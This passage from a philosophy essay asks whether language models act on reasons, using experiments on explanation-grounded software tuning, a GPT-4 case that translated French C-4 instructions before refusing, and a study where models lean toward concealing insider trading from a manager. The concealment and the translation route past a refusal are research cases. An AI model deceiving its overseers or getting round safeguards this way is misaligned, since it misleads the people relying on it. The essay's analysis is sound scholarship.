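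In another of their examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4." By the behavioural test, it had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the added sentence may have changed how it balanced helpfulness against harmlessness. It may also have refused because of the word "C-4" itself, whatever the sentence said.

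Their definition gives a precise sense in which a model can have an intention, but it doesn't show that a model has the beliefs and preferences that, according to the objection, it lacks. List's condition for causal control has a similar gap, because it can also hold when an agent's nervousness produces the action.

### Success with a wrong explanation

Recent experiments seem to support the objection in a different way. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 improve two kinds of software over repeated rounds. In each round, the model saw some measurements, proposed an explanation of what was limiting performance, chose a change, and learned the result. In the first task, it gave hints to a compiler, which turns a program into instructions for the processor. In the second, it adjusted training settings, such as learning speed,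 for a small network that classifies images.

| | Compiler hints | Training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that improved the result | 72% | 60% |
| Explanations that the measurements supported | 41% | 90% |

For one program, the model proposed a change that should have reduced cache misses. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the miss rate hardly moved from 22.2%. In the training task, the model correctly said that a new training method had made learning unstable, and limited the size of the updates. The error then rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

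Chacón Sartori attributes the difference to how much the model could observe. The processor's counters give only rough, indirect information, so the model falls back on rules of thumb from its training data. These often work, but the model is wrong about why. The training measurements are much more direct, but a correct diagnosis doesn't determine the best remedy. He concludes that models' outputs "systematically lack proper basing relations", because their successes aren't connected to correct explanations.

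The mismatch doesn't show this. For centuries, people drained marshes because they thought bad air caused malaria. Draining often worked because it removed mosquito breeding sites. Their explanation was wrong, but they still drained the marshes for the reason they gave. They may not have known why it worked, and Chacón Sartori is right to compare the compiler results to lucky success. But an action can rest on a false belief, as Othello's did. A doctor who correctly diagnoses an infection and prescribes an antibiotic that fails has still based the prescription on the diagnosis. Limiting the updates was a sensible response to unstable learning, so the model's diagnosis may well have guided its choice.

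The percentages can't settle the matter either, because they measure how often the explanations and the changes were right, not whether one influenced the other. If both rates in the training task cover the same rounds, at least 50% of rounds had both a supported explanation and a successful change. At least five in six successful changes would then have come with a supported explanation, so the two would not be completely disconnected.

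Chacón Sartori also acknowledges that he measures correct explanations indirectly. He counts an explanation as correct if the measurements changed as the model predicted, which can happen by coincidence, and he puts the uncertainty at 10 to 15 points. The tasks also differed both in how much the model could observe and in how many changes it could make, with 12 possible changes in one and 24 in the other. In the compiler task, the model's average success rate was only 33.3% when it could see five earlier rounds and 20.0% when it could see ten. He takes the decline as further evidence that the model doesn't base its choices on the feedback it accumulates, but the results for individual programs went in opposite directions.

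A better test of basing would replace the model's explanation while keeping the measurements the same. If the model has written that the processor is missing its data, the experimenter could replace this with a claim that the processor is wrongly guessing which instructions come next. If the model still chose the same change to the code, its choice probably didn't depend on the explanation. If it chose a change that suits the new explanation, then the explanation affected the choice, but we would still need to ask whether it did so through its content.

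Even if Chacón Sartori were right, this would not help the objection much. He uses terms such as "basing" for what a system does, without attributing inner experience to it, and he allows that future models might have proper basing relations. On his view, current models lack this relation, but it makes sense to ask whether they have it.

### Whose objective it is

A model's answer may also depend on someone else's objective. Shkolnikov discusses this in his work on deception, using Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely makes sense of an action and the reason that explains it. He defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective.

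He tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in a story about Alpha, a program that trades on a secret tip about a merger and then has to say whether inside information reached it. The models leaned more towards concealment when Alpha's manager did not already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. So the models' preferences were affected by whether the answer could mislead her. The effect depended heavily on wording. In Gemma, it was 59 points when the question was phrased positively and 8 when it was phrased negatively.

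Shkolnikov then gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns. This raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains, and by 3 points when concealment forfeited them. An agent pursuing returns should have become less inclined to conceal in the second case. The objective therefore influenced the answer, but apparently not because concealment would help achieve it. This looks much like a deviant chain, in which a sentence about profit makes the model more secretive whether or not secrecy is profitable. However, the comparison was exploratory, and his checks suggest that the models didn't reliably register which answer would increase returns, so they may have misread the situation.

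In another test, he compared prompts that supplied an objective and a motive for concealment with prompts that also told Alpha to conceal the source. Adding that instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. He concludes that experiments may show that an objective produced an output without showing that the objective is the model's own, because it could have come from the prompt or from training. *Machine Intentions* makes the related argument that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's.

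Davidson's distinction concerns whether someone acted on an objective, not where the objective came from. A taxi driver gets her destination from a passenger, but if she turns left because the road ahead is closed, the closure is still her reason for turning. People also get many of their aims from their parents, their employers or their hunger. Shkolnikov compares a model to someone who reads out a misleading script, and such a reader may have no deceptive aim. But the driver is not reading a script, because she would choose another road if the left turn were closed too. A model that got its concern for patients from training might likewise recommend azithromycin because of the allergy. Whether it did depends on how the allergy affected the answer.

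### A calculator with a fault

Suppose the objection is right and nothing in a language model counts as a reason. Strasser (2023) points out that philosophers usually distinguish intentional action from mere behaviour, and often assume that whatever machines do is mere behaviour. But even mere behaviour can go wrong in a way that resembles the climber's slip.

A simple calculator displays each digit with seven bars, and an 8 lights all of them. Imagine a faulty calculator on which pressing the 5 key causes a short circuit that lights every bar. Someone enters 3 + 5 and sees 8. The answer is correct, and it depends on her having pressed 5, one of the numbers that make it correct. But the calculator hasn't added anything, and it will also show 8 for 4 + 5. We can tell that it is broken without assuming that calculators have reasons.

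On this deflationary view, Model A is like the faulty calculator and Model B is like the working one. The faulty calculator's short circuit, like Model A's reaction to two words, gives the right answer in one case and wrong answers in others. Keshet could accept the comparison, since he allows that we can evaluate the outputs of systems that aren't agents. The comparison also holds if models only associate and never infer.

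The comparison is weaker in one respect, because engineers designed the calculator to add and can check the design to see which route from the keys to the display is right. Nobody designed the route from a patient's allergy to a model's recommendation, so we have to set the standard ourselves by deciding what the answer should depend on, and people with different purposes may decide differently. A hospital that doesn't fully trust its records may want a model to avoid penicillin whenever they mention a possible allergy, even one that tests have ruled out. Model A would then give the answer the hospital wanted for the patient with the negative tests, but it would still miss the patient who had reacted to ampicillin.

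The view also changes how we should read a model's explanation. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* warns that presenting a model's workings as reasons may lead people to rely too much on the model, and recommends causal explanations instead. But the sentence about the allergy caused the answer in both Model A and Model B, so a causal explanation that says only this would not tell a doctor which model she is using. She needs to know that to decide whether to trust the recommendation for her next patient.
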